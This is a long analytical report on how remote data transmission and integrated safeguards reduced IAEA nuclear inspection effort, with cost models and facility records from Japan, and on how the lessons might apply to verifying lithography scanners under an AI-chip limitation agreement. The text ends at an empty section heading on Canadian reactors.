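# Reductions in inspection effort from remote monitoring: the nuclear record and its application to lithography scanners

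## How inspection effort is measured and what remote monitoring changes

In nuclear safeguards, remote monitoring means sending data from cameras, seals and radiation detectors at a nuclear site to an inspectorate elsewhere, so that no inspector has to travel to collect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental inspectorate, began to run some of its instruments this way in 1998, hoping to inspect less often. It now calls the practice remote data transmission. Its record is also relevant to any agreement to limit the production of AI chips. Such an agreement would need some way to check on lithography scanners, the machines that print chip patterns, and these scanners produce data that could be read remotely.

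### What inspectors travel for

Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes safeguards as technical measures for verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. Most of the work relies on bookkeeping. A plant operator keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium on site, the state sends those accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, and inspectors check whether the material matches them. They count fuel assemblies, measure radiation, take samples for laboratory analysis and compare the building with the design the state declared. The inspection that takes the most effort is the physical inventory verification, usually held once a year, when inspectors check the operator's stocktaking.

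Between those inspections the IAEA relies on containment and surveillance devices, such as seals and cameras, that show whether anyone has moved or tampered with something. For example, inspectors verify the contents of a cask of spent reactor fuel once, seal the lid and leave a camera running over the hall. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the pictures show no crane above the cask, nobody has to open the cask and measure again. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. Maintaining it requires travel, because somebody has to check the seal and collect the pictures. A tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists regular return visits to collect surveillance tapes and check seals among the ordinary steps of verification.

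How often inspectors return depends largely on the timeliness goal, the time within which the IAEA wants to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The goal is shorter for material that a state could turn into a weapon quickly. The standard goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for natural uranium, which needs much more processing. A spent-fuel pond therefore needs about four checks a year, one of which can coincide with the annual inventory. Remote data transmission might replace the other three visits.

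### Person-days, calendar days, visits and trips

The IAEA's main unit of inspection effort is the person-day of inspection (PDI), a day on which one inspector has access to a facility, for at most eight hours in total. Two inspectors at a reactor from Monday to Wednesday count as six PDIs. Because the unit is a whole day, an inspector who finishes at 11 a.m. adds as much to the total as one who stays until 5 p.m. Software that shortens an inspection by three hours may therefore not reduce the number of PDIs.

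PDI also excludes travel, the work of technicians who replace failed cameras, and the work of analysts in Vienna who review the images. These omissions matter more for remote monitoring than for most changes of method, because remote monitoring shifts work to those technicians and analysts. A day of inspection at a reactor may be replaced by hours of image review or a technician's trip, yet the PDI total will still fall by a full day. The shifted work is not trivial. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an annual report to its member states, describes scheduled technical fieldwork to maintain instruments and a dedicated software tool for planning it. The same report puts the safeguards department's inventory at about 55,600 items, which cost more than €259 million.

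The IAEA's totals also leave out the time of national inspectors. *Results of Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026) reports that Japan's inspectors spent 1,954 person-days on safeguards inspections in 2025, up from 1,912 in 2024. They spent some of that time accompanying IAEA inspectors. A change that saves the IAEA a visit may also save Japan one, or it may give Japanese staff more work, and the IAEA's PDI would be the same in both cases.

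Calendar days in the field are a wider measure than PDI. They count the days inspectors spend away on verification work, which can include travel. In 2021 they also included pandemic quarantine, which made up about a seventh of the total. The IAEA counted 14,302 calendar days in the field in 2023. This figure is easily mistaken for PDI, partly because the IAEA announced that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 calendar days "at nuclear facilities" and other locations.

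The IAEA also counts activities. It conducted 3,136 "in-field verifications" in 2023, a heading that combines inspections with design information verifications (checks that a plant matches its declared design) and complementary accesses (visits to places outside the routine inspection list). Each activity counts as one, whether it takes a morning at a small laboratory or a week at a fuel plant. Dividing calendar days by activities gives about 4.6 days per activity, but that average could mean one inspector was away for most of a week or two inspectors for a couple of days each. A single trip can also include activities at several sites. The IAEA tries to arrange such trips, taking the distance between facilities into account when it decides how often to visit each.

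Measures of inspection effort can diverge depending on whether they include travel. Suppose an inspectorate makes 40 visits a year, each by two inspectors for three days, for a total of 240 person-days. If each inspector also spends two days travelling per visit, the total including travel is 400 person-days.

| | Visits | Journeys by individual inspectors | Person-days | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
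| Starting point | 40 | 80 | 240 | 400 |
| Every visit cut to two days | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Ten visits dropped | 30 | 60 | 180 | 300 |

Shortening the visits saves a third of the person-days but no trips, while dropping ten visits saves a quarter of both. Shorter visits save more person-days (80 against 60), but dropping visits saves more calendar days (100 against 80). A claim that a device "cut inspection effort by a third" therefore means little without the unit, and for a distant site the number of trips may matter more than the number of days.

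### The path of one record

Unattended monitoring and remote data transmission are often introduced together, but they save different kinds of inspection work. Unattended monitoring uses instruments that record at a facility while no inspector is present. It can spare inspectors from standing by while an operator moves fuel, and it shortens the list of things to check on arrival, but someone still has to collect the recordings on site. The IAEA defines remote data transmission as the capability to collect data at headquarters or regional offices from unattended systems. According to the IAEA, inspectors then no longer have to gather data at facilities, and staff learn early when an instrument is deteriorating.

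Designs vary, but the process is roughly as follows. A camera above a spent-fuel pond takes a picture at a set interval. Electronics inside the housing, which is built so that any attempt to open it leaves a trace, add the time and compute a digital signature, a string of numbers that depends on every bit of the file and on a secret key held in the device. The electronics also encrypt the file so that nobody can read it in transit, and store a copy locally so that a broken connection delays the record without destroying it. A radiation detector handles count rates in much the same way.

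Next, a computer fetches the file. In older arrangements, a computer at the site gathered the output of several instruments and passed it on. The IAEA has been moving towards polling cameras and radiation sensors directly where it can, and says this makes collection more secure and reliable. The encrypted file travels over an ordinary communications link, and software at the other end decrypts it and checks its signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered a single pixel or shifted the time by a minute.

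Data authentication provides evidence that data came from the stated instrument and that nobody altered them. It does not establish that the scene in front of a camera was genuine. If someone hung a photograph of an undisturbed spent fuel pond in front of the lens, the camera would still produce validly signed images. Seals on the equipment, overlapping instruments and the chance that an inspector will arrive unannounced make this kind of deception harder.

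A person or a program must then review the record. For camera footage, a person used to page through long runs of nearly identical images. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software for this task at seven facilities in Canada and reported a substantial cut in the time inspectors spend on review. Over the preceding year it had also authorised its Integrated Review and Analysis Package, a program it developed with the European Commission for reviewing instrument data, at more than 20 additional facilities. These tools save labour, but the savings do not reduce PDI where the review takes place in Vienna.

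The savings from remote monitoring depend on the instruments working, since a failed camera can require a technician's trip and perhaps a remeasurement. For the year to June 2025, the IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its surveillance systems, measuring instruments and electronic seals in the field, calculated as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. This figure does not measure how often the data links stayed up.

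### Rules that also reduce visits

While the IAEA was connecting its instruments for remote monitoring, it was also changing what it required of inspectors. Under the usual arrangement, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors concentrated on the material that a state had declared. Undeclared nuclear work was discovered in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, and the IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving a model additional protocol. A state that adopts an additional protocol reports on more of its nuclear activities, such as mining, research and exports, and lets inspectors into more places. By the end of June 2025, 144 states had one in force.

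With that extra access, the IAEA can look for hidden activities as well as missing material. If it finds no sign of either, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) reported in *Publication of the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025* that the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 138 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol that year. For the other 63, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities.

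Once the IAEA has drawn a broader conclusion for a state, it can apply integrated safeguards, a reduced and recombined set of inspection measures. The reasoning is clearest for spent fuel. The plutonium in it can't be used in a weapon until someone separates it in a reprocessing plant. If the IAEA is satisfied that a state has no hidden reprocessing plant, it has less reason to check the fuel every three months, and under integrated safeguards it relaxed the goal to a year. Some random inspections, with little or no notice, replace most of the scheduled interim visits, so that a would-be diverter can't count on any period being free of inspections. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency records that 71 of the 75 states with a broader conclusion in 2024 were under integrated safeguards.

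The IAEA is still changing its rules for planning inspections. It now considers how a given state could acquire weapons material and how long each route would take, and it checks routes more often and more intensively if they are short or involve sensitive material. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states with a broader conclusion, and the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. Those reductions came from the change in planning rather than from cameras.

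### Telling the two causes apart

Visits to a site may therefore fall because equipment replaced them or because the rules required fewer. The timing makes these two causes hard to separate. Remote transmission began in 1998, a year after the additional protocol, and both spread through the following decade, often in the same countries. The IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for Japan for every year from 2003 onward, and Japan is also among the states whose facilities it has equipped most heavily. A decline in Japanese inspection days after 2003 would therefore support both explanations.

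Better dates would help, but they would not fully separate the effects of remote monitoring and the new rules, because the two interact. A hypothetical reactor gets four visits a year. Under the old rules, cameras with a data link would cut that to two. The new rules without a data link would also cut it to two, and both changes together would cut it to one. The cameras account for two of the three visits saved if they are counted first, but only one if the rules are. Both figures are valid, but the smaller one is more useful to someone deciding whether to install equipment where the rules have already changed. The IAEA may also accept fewer visits under the new rules partly because it knows that instruments are monitoring the site, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

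The clearest evidence comes from cases where one change happened without the other, such as a facility that got a data link while its timeliness goal stayed the same. Totals for the whole agency are harder to interpret because the workload keeps growing. The IAEA said that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards continued to rise in 2024, so total inspection days could stay flat even if individual facilities needed fewer.

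### The present scale

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2023 it monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission, about 12% of the 1,367 facilities and other locations under safeguards. This share understates the importance of the practice, because the total includes many small sites that hold little material and would justify few visits anyway. In 2022 the IAEA had access to more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states, which suggests roughly ten per connected facility.

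The number of connected sites is likely to grow. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA approved routine transmission of monitoring data from power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Its draft plan for a large plutonium-fuel plant under construction in Japan also relies extensively on such transmission. The IAEA lists wider use of remote monitoring among the priorities it seeks contributions for.

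The United States and China, which together owe 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a repost from the journal Pearls and Irritations. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

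### Lithography scanners

A scanner is a lithography machine that projects circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Light passes through a patterned plate called a mask or, in the most advanced machines, reflects off it. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image, and the mask and wafer move in step so that a narrow band of light sweeps across one small field of the wafer after another. Each wafer goes through this dozens of times to build up its layers before the factory cuts it into chips. Manufacturers have no other practical way to make advanced AI chips in quantity, and very few companies can build scanners. If governments agreed to limit AI chips, each would have to declare what its factories produce, and the others would want evidence, as they do for uranium. Scanners are a natural place to look for that evidence because every wafer has to pass through them, so the number of exposures limits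 the number of chips. Inspectors would want to know that the declared scanners were where they should be, that their output matched the declaration, and that nobody was running others in secret. Scanners already log their own operation, so inspectors might be able to read the logs remotely. But while the IAEA chooses its own cameras and controls their keys, a scanner belongs to the factory under inspection, whose owner would have the access and the motive to alter the logs.

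## Cost models and forecasts made before systems were installed

Several years before routine transmission began in 1998, the IAEA was estimating what remote monitoring might save. In 1993 it launched Programme 93+2, a planned two-year review of ways to make safeguards stronger and cheaper. Most of the programme dealt with detecting undeclared nuclear activities, and it led to the additional protocol, but one of its tasks was to find measures that would reduce the cost of existing inspections.

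### The Programme 93+2 method

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1994) put staff at 60% of the cost of safeguards, equipment at 13% and travel at 13%. The IAEA considered it unrealistic to cut trained staff, because the number of facilities and the amount of material under safeguards were still growing. Saving an inspection day would therefore free an inspector to work elsewhere rather than reduce the payroll. Any cash savings would have to come largely from travel, while new instruments would add to equipment costs.

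The IAEA's accounts recorded spending by type of expense, so staff had to collect unit costs from individual facilities. These included fares and subsistence, the time each kind of measurement took, and the costs of checking and replacing seals and of buying, installing, servicing and reviewing each type of camera. With these figures, staff could easily estimate what the IAEA would save by making fewer interim inspections, the visits between annual inventories. Changes to the work done during an inspection were harder to cost, because the cost of a measurement varied from plant to plant. The unit costs also left out much of the supporting work, such as analysing inspection data and following up discrepancies.

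The IAEA planned a fuller calculation for unattended instruments. Staff would first list every situation in which inspectors had to measure material, and estimate how many PDIs a year this took. They would then look for instruments that could make the measurements without an inspector, and judge whether these were feasible, whether anyone could authenticate their data and whether they would be as effective as an inspector. Next, they would add up the costs of equipment, installation and maintenance, spread over the years of use, and include the effort of reviewing the data on site and at headquarters. Subtracting the savings in inspection effort and travel would give a cumulative net cost.

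Some plants already had such instruments. At CANDU reactors, which are of a Canadian design that operators can refuel while the reactor runs, counters recorded bundles of spent fuel as they left the reactor. The IAEA saw further uses in monitoring tanks at reprocessing plants and transfers of spent fuel to dry storage. It had made provisional estimates of the inspection effort these applications would save, but its description of the task did not include them.

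The programme also considered having recordings mailed or transmitted electronically from a plant, instead of sending an inspector to collect them. In 1992 and 1993 the IAEA tested the first method with Finland, Hungary and Sweden, whose national authorities mailed it surveillance tapes for review. Both methods would need new equipment to protect the data. In *IAEA safeguards in the 1990s* (1995), Pellaud, who then headed the safeguards department, and Hooper expected either method to reduce the number of interim visits. They preferred transmission wherever the telephone system was modern enough, with mail as a stopgap elsewhere.

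Mailing a tape saves an inspector the same trip as transmitting a file, if someone at the plant can change the tape and nothing else there needs an inspector. Much of the expected saving in travel therefore did not depend on fast data links, whose advantage is earlier warning.

The IAEA's planners did not expect the total cost of safeguards to fall. In March 1995, the agency argued in a proposal to its board that stronger measures would allow it to drop or reduce others (reproduced in IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System*, 1995). By that December, it expected the measures that needed new legal authority to be cost-neutral after a short-term increase (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System*, 1996). New tasks would use up the savings from reducing old ones, which is another reason agency-wide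 totals could stay flat.

### Trials at static stores

In mid-January 1996, two digital cameras and an electronic seal at a Swiss facility began sending data to Vienna by satellite. They monitored a room with a vault that held direct-use material, which a state could make into a weapon without irradiating or enriching it further. The IAEA also ran demonstrations in the United States and South Africa. All of them included authentication, which the IAEA required, and encryption, which the host states required. The aim was to inspect less often by combining such equipment with unannounced inspections.

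A vault is a favourable place to try remote monitoring. Little moves there, so reviewers have few events to explain, and direct-use material needs frequent checks, so there are many visits to replace. The trials could show that protected data would reach Vienna from a vault, but they were a poor guide to the savings at a busy fuel plant, where instruments record constant movement and inspectors also have to measure the material.

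### The forecast for integrated safeguards

Xerri and Nackaerts (2004) forecast that integrated safeguards, the change in inspection rules, would save about 5% of all person-days of inspection (PDI), and about 20% at reactors and plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel. The two figures are consistent if those facilities accounted for about a quarter of all PDI and the rest saved nothing, since 20% of a quarter is 5%. Their share could also have been larger if extra work elsewhere cancelled some of the saving.

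The relaxed goal for spent fuel removes the need for three of the four yearly checks. Effort falls less sharply, even at 20%, because the remaining annual inventory takes more effort than an interim visit, random inspections replace some of the visits that the IAEA drops, and not every state qualifies for the new rules.

The other facilities save less because of the material they handle. In a study from about 2013, the US Argonne and Savannah River National Laboratories reproduced an IAEA advisory group's estimates of how long a state would need to turn different materials into weapon components. Plutonium in irradiated fuel would take one to three months and low-enriched uranium about a year, but separated plutonium oxide would take only one to three weeks. A state that diverted separated plutonium would not need a hidden reprocessing plant, so the IAEA's confidence that no such plant exists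 is little reason to inspect that material less often.

Plutonium sites also require many inspection days. In *The site approach*, Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues attributed Japan's continuing high number of person-days of inspection (PDI) under integrated safeguards to its large and complex fuel cycle. At Tokai, which has both a reprocessing plant and a plutonium-fuel plant, the IAEA kept resident inspectors and planned an average of 30 to 36 random inspections a year.

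Equipment could save more than the 5% forecast. Programme 93+2 had identified uses for unattended instruments at reprocessing and plutonium-fuel plants, where the new rules would save least. Much of the saving there would come from not having an inspector present during measurements, which a plant could achieve without sending any data off site.

### Later studies of spent fuel

The Argonne and Savannah River laboratories considered stores where spent fuel might stay for more than 50 years. By 2011, plutonium in reactor cores and spent fuel made up over three-quarters of all material under safeguards, counted in significant quantities. If quarterly checks continued, inspection work would grow with the stock. The laboratories regarded remote monitoring as ideal for these stores because the fuel rarely moves once a store is full.

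One example was Embalse, a CANDU plant in Argentina that moves spent fuel from a pond into dry storage silos. Neutron detectors on the transport flask confirmed that it contained nuclear material, gamma detectors on the silos registered each basket going in, and cameras watched the truck and the silos, so no inspector had to be there constantly during transfers. However, the recordings stayed in sealed cabinets on site, and inspectors came for a week every 45 days to review them, with unannounced inspections in between. The scheduled visits add up to about eight a year, or roughly 40 person-days of inspection (PDIs) for each inspector on the team if a week means five working days.

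Staff in Vienna could do much of that review over a data link. Inspectors would still have to verify the annual inventory and some transfers, examine operating records and check the equipment for tampering. Argonne National Laboratory expected remote monitoring to reduce the inspection effort a facility needed, by an amount that depended on the facility's complexity, its material and the performance of the equipment. The IAEA would review the requirement each year and try to reduce it as experience accumulated, so the full saving would not be immediate.

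The study also warned that cameras and seals need installation, repair, replacement and data review, and that the IAEA should always assess whether they are worth the cost. This matters especially for long-term storage, because a store that operates for a century will need ten sets of equipment if each set lasts ten years.

In *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*, a 2022 review for Sandia National Laboratories, Smartt considered it already demonstrated that remote transmission can reduce inspection effort and cost. Smartt expected further uses at the growing number of dry-storage casks and at plants that package spent fuel for burial, which might otherwise need inspectors on site. Small reactors in remote places were another candidate. The obstacles included reluctance among states, the difficulty of securing and analysing the data, and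 the need for reliable power and communications. Each avoided trip saves more at a remote site, but the connection may cost more and fail more often.

### When the equipment pays for itself

The Programme 93+2 method amounts to a simple calculation:

*Net yearly saving = (trips avoided × cost per trip) + (days avoided × value per day) − yearly equipment cost − servicing trips − data links − review time*

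The yearly equipment cost is the price of buying and installing the equipment divided by the number of years it lasts, ignoring interest. At 4% interest, a €100,000 system with a ten-year life would cost about €12,300 a year instead of €10,000.

Suppose two inspectors visit a spent-fuel store four times a year for one day each time, using eight PDIs and making eight individual trips. If remote monitoring reduces the four visits to one, it saves six PDIs and six trips. At €2,000 per trip for fares, hotels and subsistence, the saving is €12,000 a year. A technician's annual trip to service the equipment reduces this to €10,000. The equipment costs €100,000 and lasts ten years, so its annual cost of €10,000 cancels the remaining saving. The data link and the review of the pictures are additional costs.

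The result is sensitive to each assumption. The following table shows how it changes when one assumption is varied at a time, still leaving out data links, review and the value of inspectors' time.

| Case | Trips saved, less one by a technician | Travel saving per year | Equipment cost per year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Nearby site, €500 a trip | 5 | €2,500 | €10,000 | −€7,500 |
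| Distant site, €4,000 a trip | 5 | €20,000 | €10,000 | +€10,000 |
| Twelve visits cut to one | 21 | €42,000 | €10,000 | +€32,000 |
| Two visits cut to one | 1 | €2,000 | €10,000 | −€8,000 |
| Equipment lasts 5 years | 5 | €10,000 | €20,000 | −€10,000 |
| Equipment lasts 15 years | 5 | €10,000 | €6,700 | +€3,300 |

The savings from equipment depend most on how often inspectors visit, so they are smaller where new rules have already cut visits. Regional offices also reduce these savings, because each avoided trip saves less money when inspectors live nearby. Under Programme 93+2, the IAEA considered expanding its offices in Tokyo and Toronto and opening others to reduce travel costs. Because some measures reduce the savings from others, the IAEA could not simply add up the savings from every measure on its list.

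Data links and review raise the break-even point. If they cost €4,000 a year together, the starting case loses €4,000. It would break even if a trip cost €2,800, if the equipment lasted almost 17 years, or if the system replaced four two-person visits a year instead of three. A cheaper link helps somewhat. Kikuchi and colleagues cite an IAEA recommendation to send data over the local telephone network only as far as the agency's office at a site, but this requires the agency to have an office there.

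Including the value of inspectors' time can turn the €4,000 loss into a gain. If each one-day visit also involves two days of travel, the six avoided trips free 18 working days, only six of which count as PDI. The technician's trip takes three, leaving 15. The savings cover the loss if each of those days is worth about €270 to the IAEA, which is a low threshold for a skilled inspector. But the IAEA gains nothing from the freed days unless it has other work to fill them. It had such work in the 1990s, because its workload was growing and it did not plan to cut staff.

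Equipment life affects the agency's budget as well as the costs at a single site. The safeguards department uses its equipment at headquarters and in 59 states. In 2025 the IAEA valued its safeguards assets at €313 million, including €259 million of equipment as well as infrastructure such as laboratory buildings. If the equipment lasted ten years on average, replacing it at the original prices would cost about €26 million a year. With a seven-year life, it would cost €37 million a year. Only some of this equipment transmits data, so these figures are not the cost of remote monitoring. The IAEA expects that from the late 2020s its replacement needs will exceed past contributions, and it was still discussing who would pay for a retrofit of Canadian reactor sites. Any forecast should therefore include the cost of a second set of equipment.

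Calculations for single sites can also overstate the travel saved. If an inspector covers three plants on one trip and only one of them gets a data link, the inspector still has to fly out for the other two, so the IAEA saves a PDI but no fare. Connecting all three might save the fare. Failures that lead to unplanned visits also reduce the saving. In the starting case, one such visit by two inspectors costs €4,000, or two-fifths of the year's net travel saving.

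The calculation leaves out some benefits. The planners of the 1990s also wanted to reduce inspectors' radiation exposure and the disruption to plant operators. A system that loses money might still be worthwhile for those reasons, or because it detects a diversion sooner.

A model of this kind can show how many visits a system must replace to pay for itself. It cannot predict the actual number, which depends on what the host state permits and on how far the IAEA will accept a transmitted record in place of an inspection. The six PDIs saved in the example may be optimistic for a single system. The IAEA reported saving 277 PDIs through remote monitoring in 2010, or about one for each of the 258 systems able to transmit by March 2011.

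## Facility records from Japan and Canada

The plutonium plants at Tokai, Japan, gained remote monitoring while their timeliness goal stayed the same. When Japan moved to integrated safeguards in September 2004, the IAEA relaxed the goal for spent fuel but kept the one-month goal for plutonium oxide at Tokai. Any reduction in inspection effort there had to come from a more efficient way of meeting the same goal. In Canada, the rules for moving spent fuel changed in 2007, and a large retrofit of monitoring equipment is still under way.

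### The plutonium fuel plant at Tokai

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility started up in 1987 to make fuel for two fast reactors, Joyo and Monju. The fuel is mixed oxide (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Machines do most of the handling, which protects staff from radiation but makes it hard for inspectors to reach the material. In 1988 the operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States therefore developed an instrument that measures plutonium without an inspector present. A crane carries each canister of powder past the instrument on the way into or out of the store. Detectors count the neutrons the canister emits, which indicate how much plutonium it holds. A sensor records the direction of travel, and a camera photographs the canister's number. Since an upgrade in 2005, the instrument has been able to send its readings to an inspectors' office.

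The 11 interim inspections a year still took 14 PDIs each, or 154 in total, according to Nagatani, Asano and colleagues in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*. Each lasted two days and so needed the equivalent of seven inspectors. The annual inventory verification lasted three days and added about 25 PDIs, or about 30 according to a presentation by the same engineers (Asano, Takahashi and colleagues, *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*). The engineers worked for the plant's operator, and their counts do not separate IAEA inspectors from Japanese ones. The operator's staff spent more than twice as many days supporting the inspections, and the plant stopped work for 25 days a year.

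Much of the inspection work remained because the unattended instruments covered the stores at either end of the plant. In the stores, inspectors only had to review camera images at the interim inspections. Between the stores, the plant turned powder into pellets, pellets into fuel rods and rods into assemblies, and inspectors had to measure and sample that material themselves.

The figure of 154 PDIs describes the routine after the 2005 upgrade, so monthly visits continued even after one store began sending its readings to an office. The timeliness goal was still one month, and inspectors still had to check the rest of the plant. This was a small test of one instrument at one plant, but it is a rare case in which a data link was added without a change in the inspection rules.

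In 2004 the operator proposed a larger change. It would declare its material accounts about weekly instead of monthly, and inspectors would check them just as often. Remote monitoring would cover the whole plant, and random inspections would then replace the monthly ones.

| | Existing routine | Planned routine |
|---|---|---|
| Interim inspections per year | 11, scheduled | Up to 10, random |
| PDIs per interim inspection | 14 | 2 |
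| PDIs for all interim inspections | 154 | 20 |
| PDIs for the annual inventory | 25 to 30 | 25 to 30 |
| Days the plant stops | 25 | 3 |

The plan would cut the plant's total by about three-quarters, from roughly 180 PDIs to 50 or slightly fewer. Almost all of the saving comes from smaller inspections. Dropping one of the 11 visits saves 14 PDIs, and sending only two inspectors for one day to each of the other ten saves 120.

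A random inspection takes less effort partly because it checks less. Inspectors measure material in a randomly chosen area instead of the whole plant. They measure waste and the plutonium stuck inside equipment only at the annual inventory and during breaks between production campaigns. The monthly inspections had been fairly light too. Asano and colleagues list an 80% chance that the measurements at a monthly inspection would miss a diversion, compared with 10% at the annual one. The planned routine relied on the operator not knowing when or where inspectors would look, and on instruments to follow the material between inspections.

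The hard part was inspecting the plant while it was running. Under the proposed procedure, inspectors would announce themselves at 8:30 a.m., when the working day began. Within about 20 minutes, the operator's computer would produce a list of all the material, and inspectors would choose what to measure before material began moving at 9 a.m. If they chose material already inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, they would watch it with portable cameras until work on it finished, then measure it. The plant would gain 22 working days a year, about a month of normal production.

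### The Tokai site approach

In 2005 the IAEA proposed extending this plan to the whole Tokai site. The site also had a reprocessing plant, which separated plutonium from spent fuel as a nitrate solution, and a conversion plant, which turned the solution into MOX powder for the fuel plants. Japan and the IAEA chose the site because inspecting it took many PDIs and it already had advanced measuring systems. They agreed on the concept in March 2007 and began a three-year test in August 2008.

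Previously, inspectors planned their work separately for each plant, even though neighbouring plants held the same kind of material. An operator who removed a canister of powder from one plant could in principle borrow a similar canister from another before an inspection. The new approach divided the site into sectors by the form of the material, regardless of which plant held it. For example, powder waiting to leave the conversion plant and powder waiting to enter the fuel plant belonged to the same sector.

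Unattended detectors, cameras or resident inspectors checked material moving between sectors. Random inspections covered some small transfers between the fuel plants. The detectors and cameras sent their data to the IAEA's office at the site and to its regional office in Tokyo. Because these systems covered all the main flows, inspectors did not have to rely entirely on the operator's figures to calculate how much material each sector should contain.

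The operators also declared their flows and stocks every week or month. Inspectors used these declarations for near-real-time accountancy, which means calculating the material balance frequently while a plant runs. If a sector starts the week with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 10 and ships 8, it should hold 102. If measurements find 101.8, the missing 0.2 kilograms may be a measurement error, but a similar shortfall every week would suggest that someone is removing material.

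Flow measurements and declarations do not establish that the declared material is physically present. Inspectors checked this through random inspections, in which they could enter a chosen sector about two hours after giving notice.

By about 2010, Japan's national inspectors were spending about 30% fewer PDIs at Tokai than under the conventional approach, according to Kikuchi and colleagues, who worked for Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, the site's operator and the science ministry. They suggested that the IAEA might achieve a similar reduction, because national and IAEA inspectors inspect together, but they did not report the IAEA's own PDIs.

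The 30% saving for national inspectors also leaves out standby time. Two national inspectors had to stand by in case the IAEA called a random inspection, and waiting does not count as inspection. If they waited on each of about 240 working days, that would take 480 staff days a year. The 30 to 36 random inspections planned each year would themselves use only 60 to 72 PDIs, at two inspectors for one day each. A 30% saving would exceed 480 days only if national inspectors had previously spent more than 1,600 PDIs a year at Tokai, which would be a lot for one site, given that they spent 1,954 in the whole of Japan in 2025. Inspectors on standby can presumably do some other work, so the time lost is probably less than 480 days.

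The measured saving for the site is much smaller than the three-quarters planned for the fuel plant, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different inspectors and different plants. One likely reason for the gap is that the reprocessing plant kept its resident inspectors, whose work random inspections did not replace.

It is also unclear how much of the 30% came from remote monitoring. The random inspections reduced the number of inspectors needed, but Kikuchi and colleagues thought it would be hard to meet the timeliness goal at a large plutonium plant with such inspections alone. In their view, the flow measurements and frequent declarations were needed too. Any division of the saving between the inspections and these other measures would be somewhat arbitrary. At the same time, Japan and the IAEA arranged for a Japanese laboratory to analyse all the samples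 from the site and share the results. This also saved effort, because fewer samples had to go to the IAEA, but it did not depend on a data link.

### Three other results from Japan

In 2014, the operator of the conversion plant at Tokai wanted to restart production to convert its remaining plutonium solution into powder, because the solution carried a risk of hydrogen explosions. This required a different inspection arrangement, since the IAEA and Japan had designed the plant's random inspections for a period between production campaigns, when the material was mostly not being moved. A running plant is harder to inspect at short notice, and returning to conventional inspections could have required more inspector time.

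*Operator's Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme against the Process Operation* (Ishiyama, Mukai and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme the operator proposed, intended to avoid any increase in PDIs or any loss in the chance of detecting a diversion. Inspections took place on fixed days, and inspectors had less material to verify. In return, the operator provided remote monitoring data and more timely accounts to make up for the lost surprise. The scheme began in March 2014, and after two years Ishiyama and colleagues considered it a success, although it gave the operator more work. If PDIs stayed level, comparing the years before and after would show no saving, even if the scheme had prevented an increase.

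The Fuels Monitoring Facility at Oarai, another nuclear site near Tokai, expected its inspection days to rise. The laboratory examines used fuel from the Joyo reactor in hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms. Inspectors previously spent five PDIs a year there, two on an annual inventory and design check and one on each of three interim inspections. The IAEA introduced integrated safeguards there in October 2010 and relaxed the laboratory's timeliness goal from three months to a year. Cameras along the route between the laboratory and the reactor began sending pictures to Vienna over the internet.

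The relaxed goal removed the three interim inspections, but the new approach added about three random inspections of fuel transfers and at least one to look for undeclared activities, so the expected total was six PDIs. Miyaji, Kawakami and colleagues explain in *Experience of Integrated Safeguards Approach for Large-scale Hot Cell Laboratory* that an inspector at a transfer would measure the neutrons at the surface of the transport cask to confirm that it contained nuclear material. The cameras would show where the cask went, but not what was inside it.

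The laboratory's staff expected to benefit much more. They had spent an average of 52 working days on each annual or interim inspection, or about 208 a year, partly because they had to take material out of storage and display it at the hot-cell windows. Under the new approach, they expected to spend 52 days on the annual inventory and at least 24 on monthly reports of their plans, excluding standby time. The operator's workload would therefore fall by more than half, while the number of PDIs would rise by one.

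The laboratory was a small part of the site. Around the time the new approach began, Miyaji and colleagues, most of whom worked for the operator, forecast that PDIs at Joyo would fall by almost half and the total for Oarai by about a third. These forecasts are similar to the 30% reduction at Tokai, but the causes were partly different because the IAEA had also relaxed a timeliness goal at Oarai.

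### Why Canadian reactors need so many inspections

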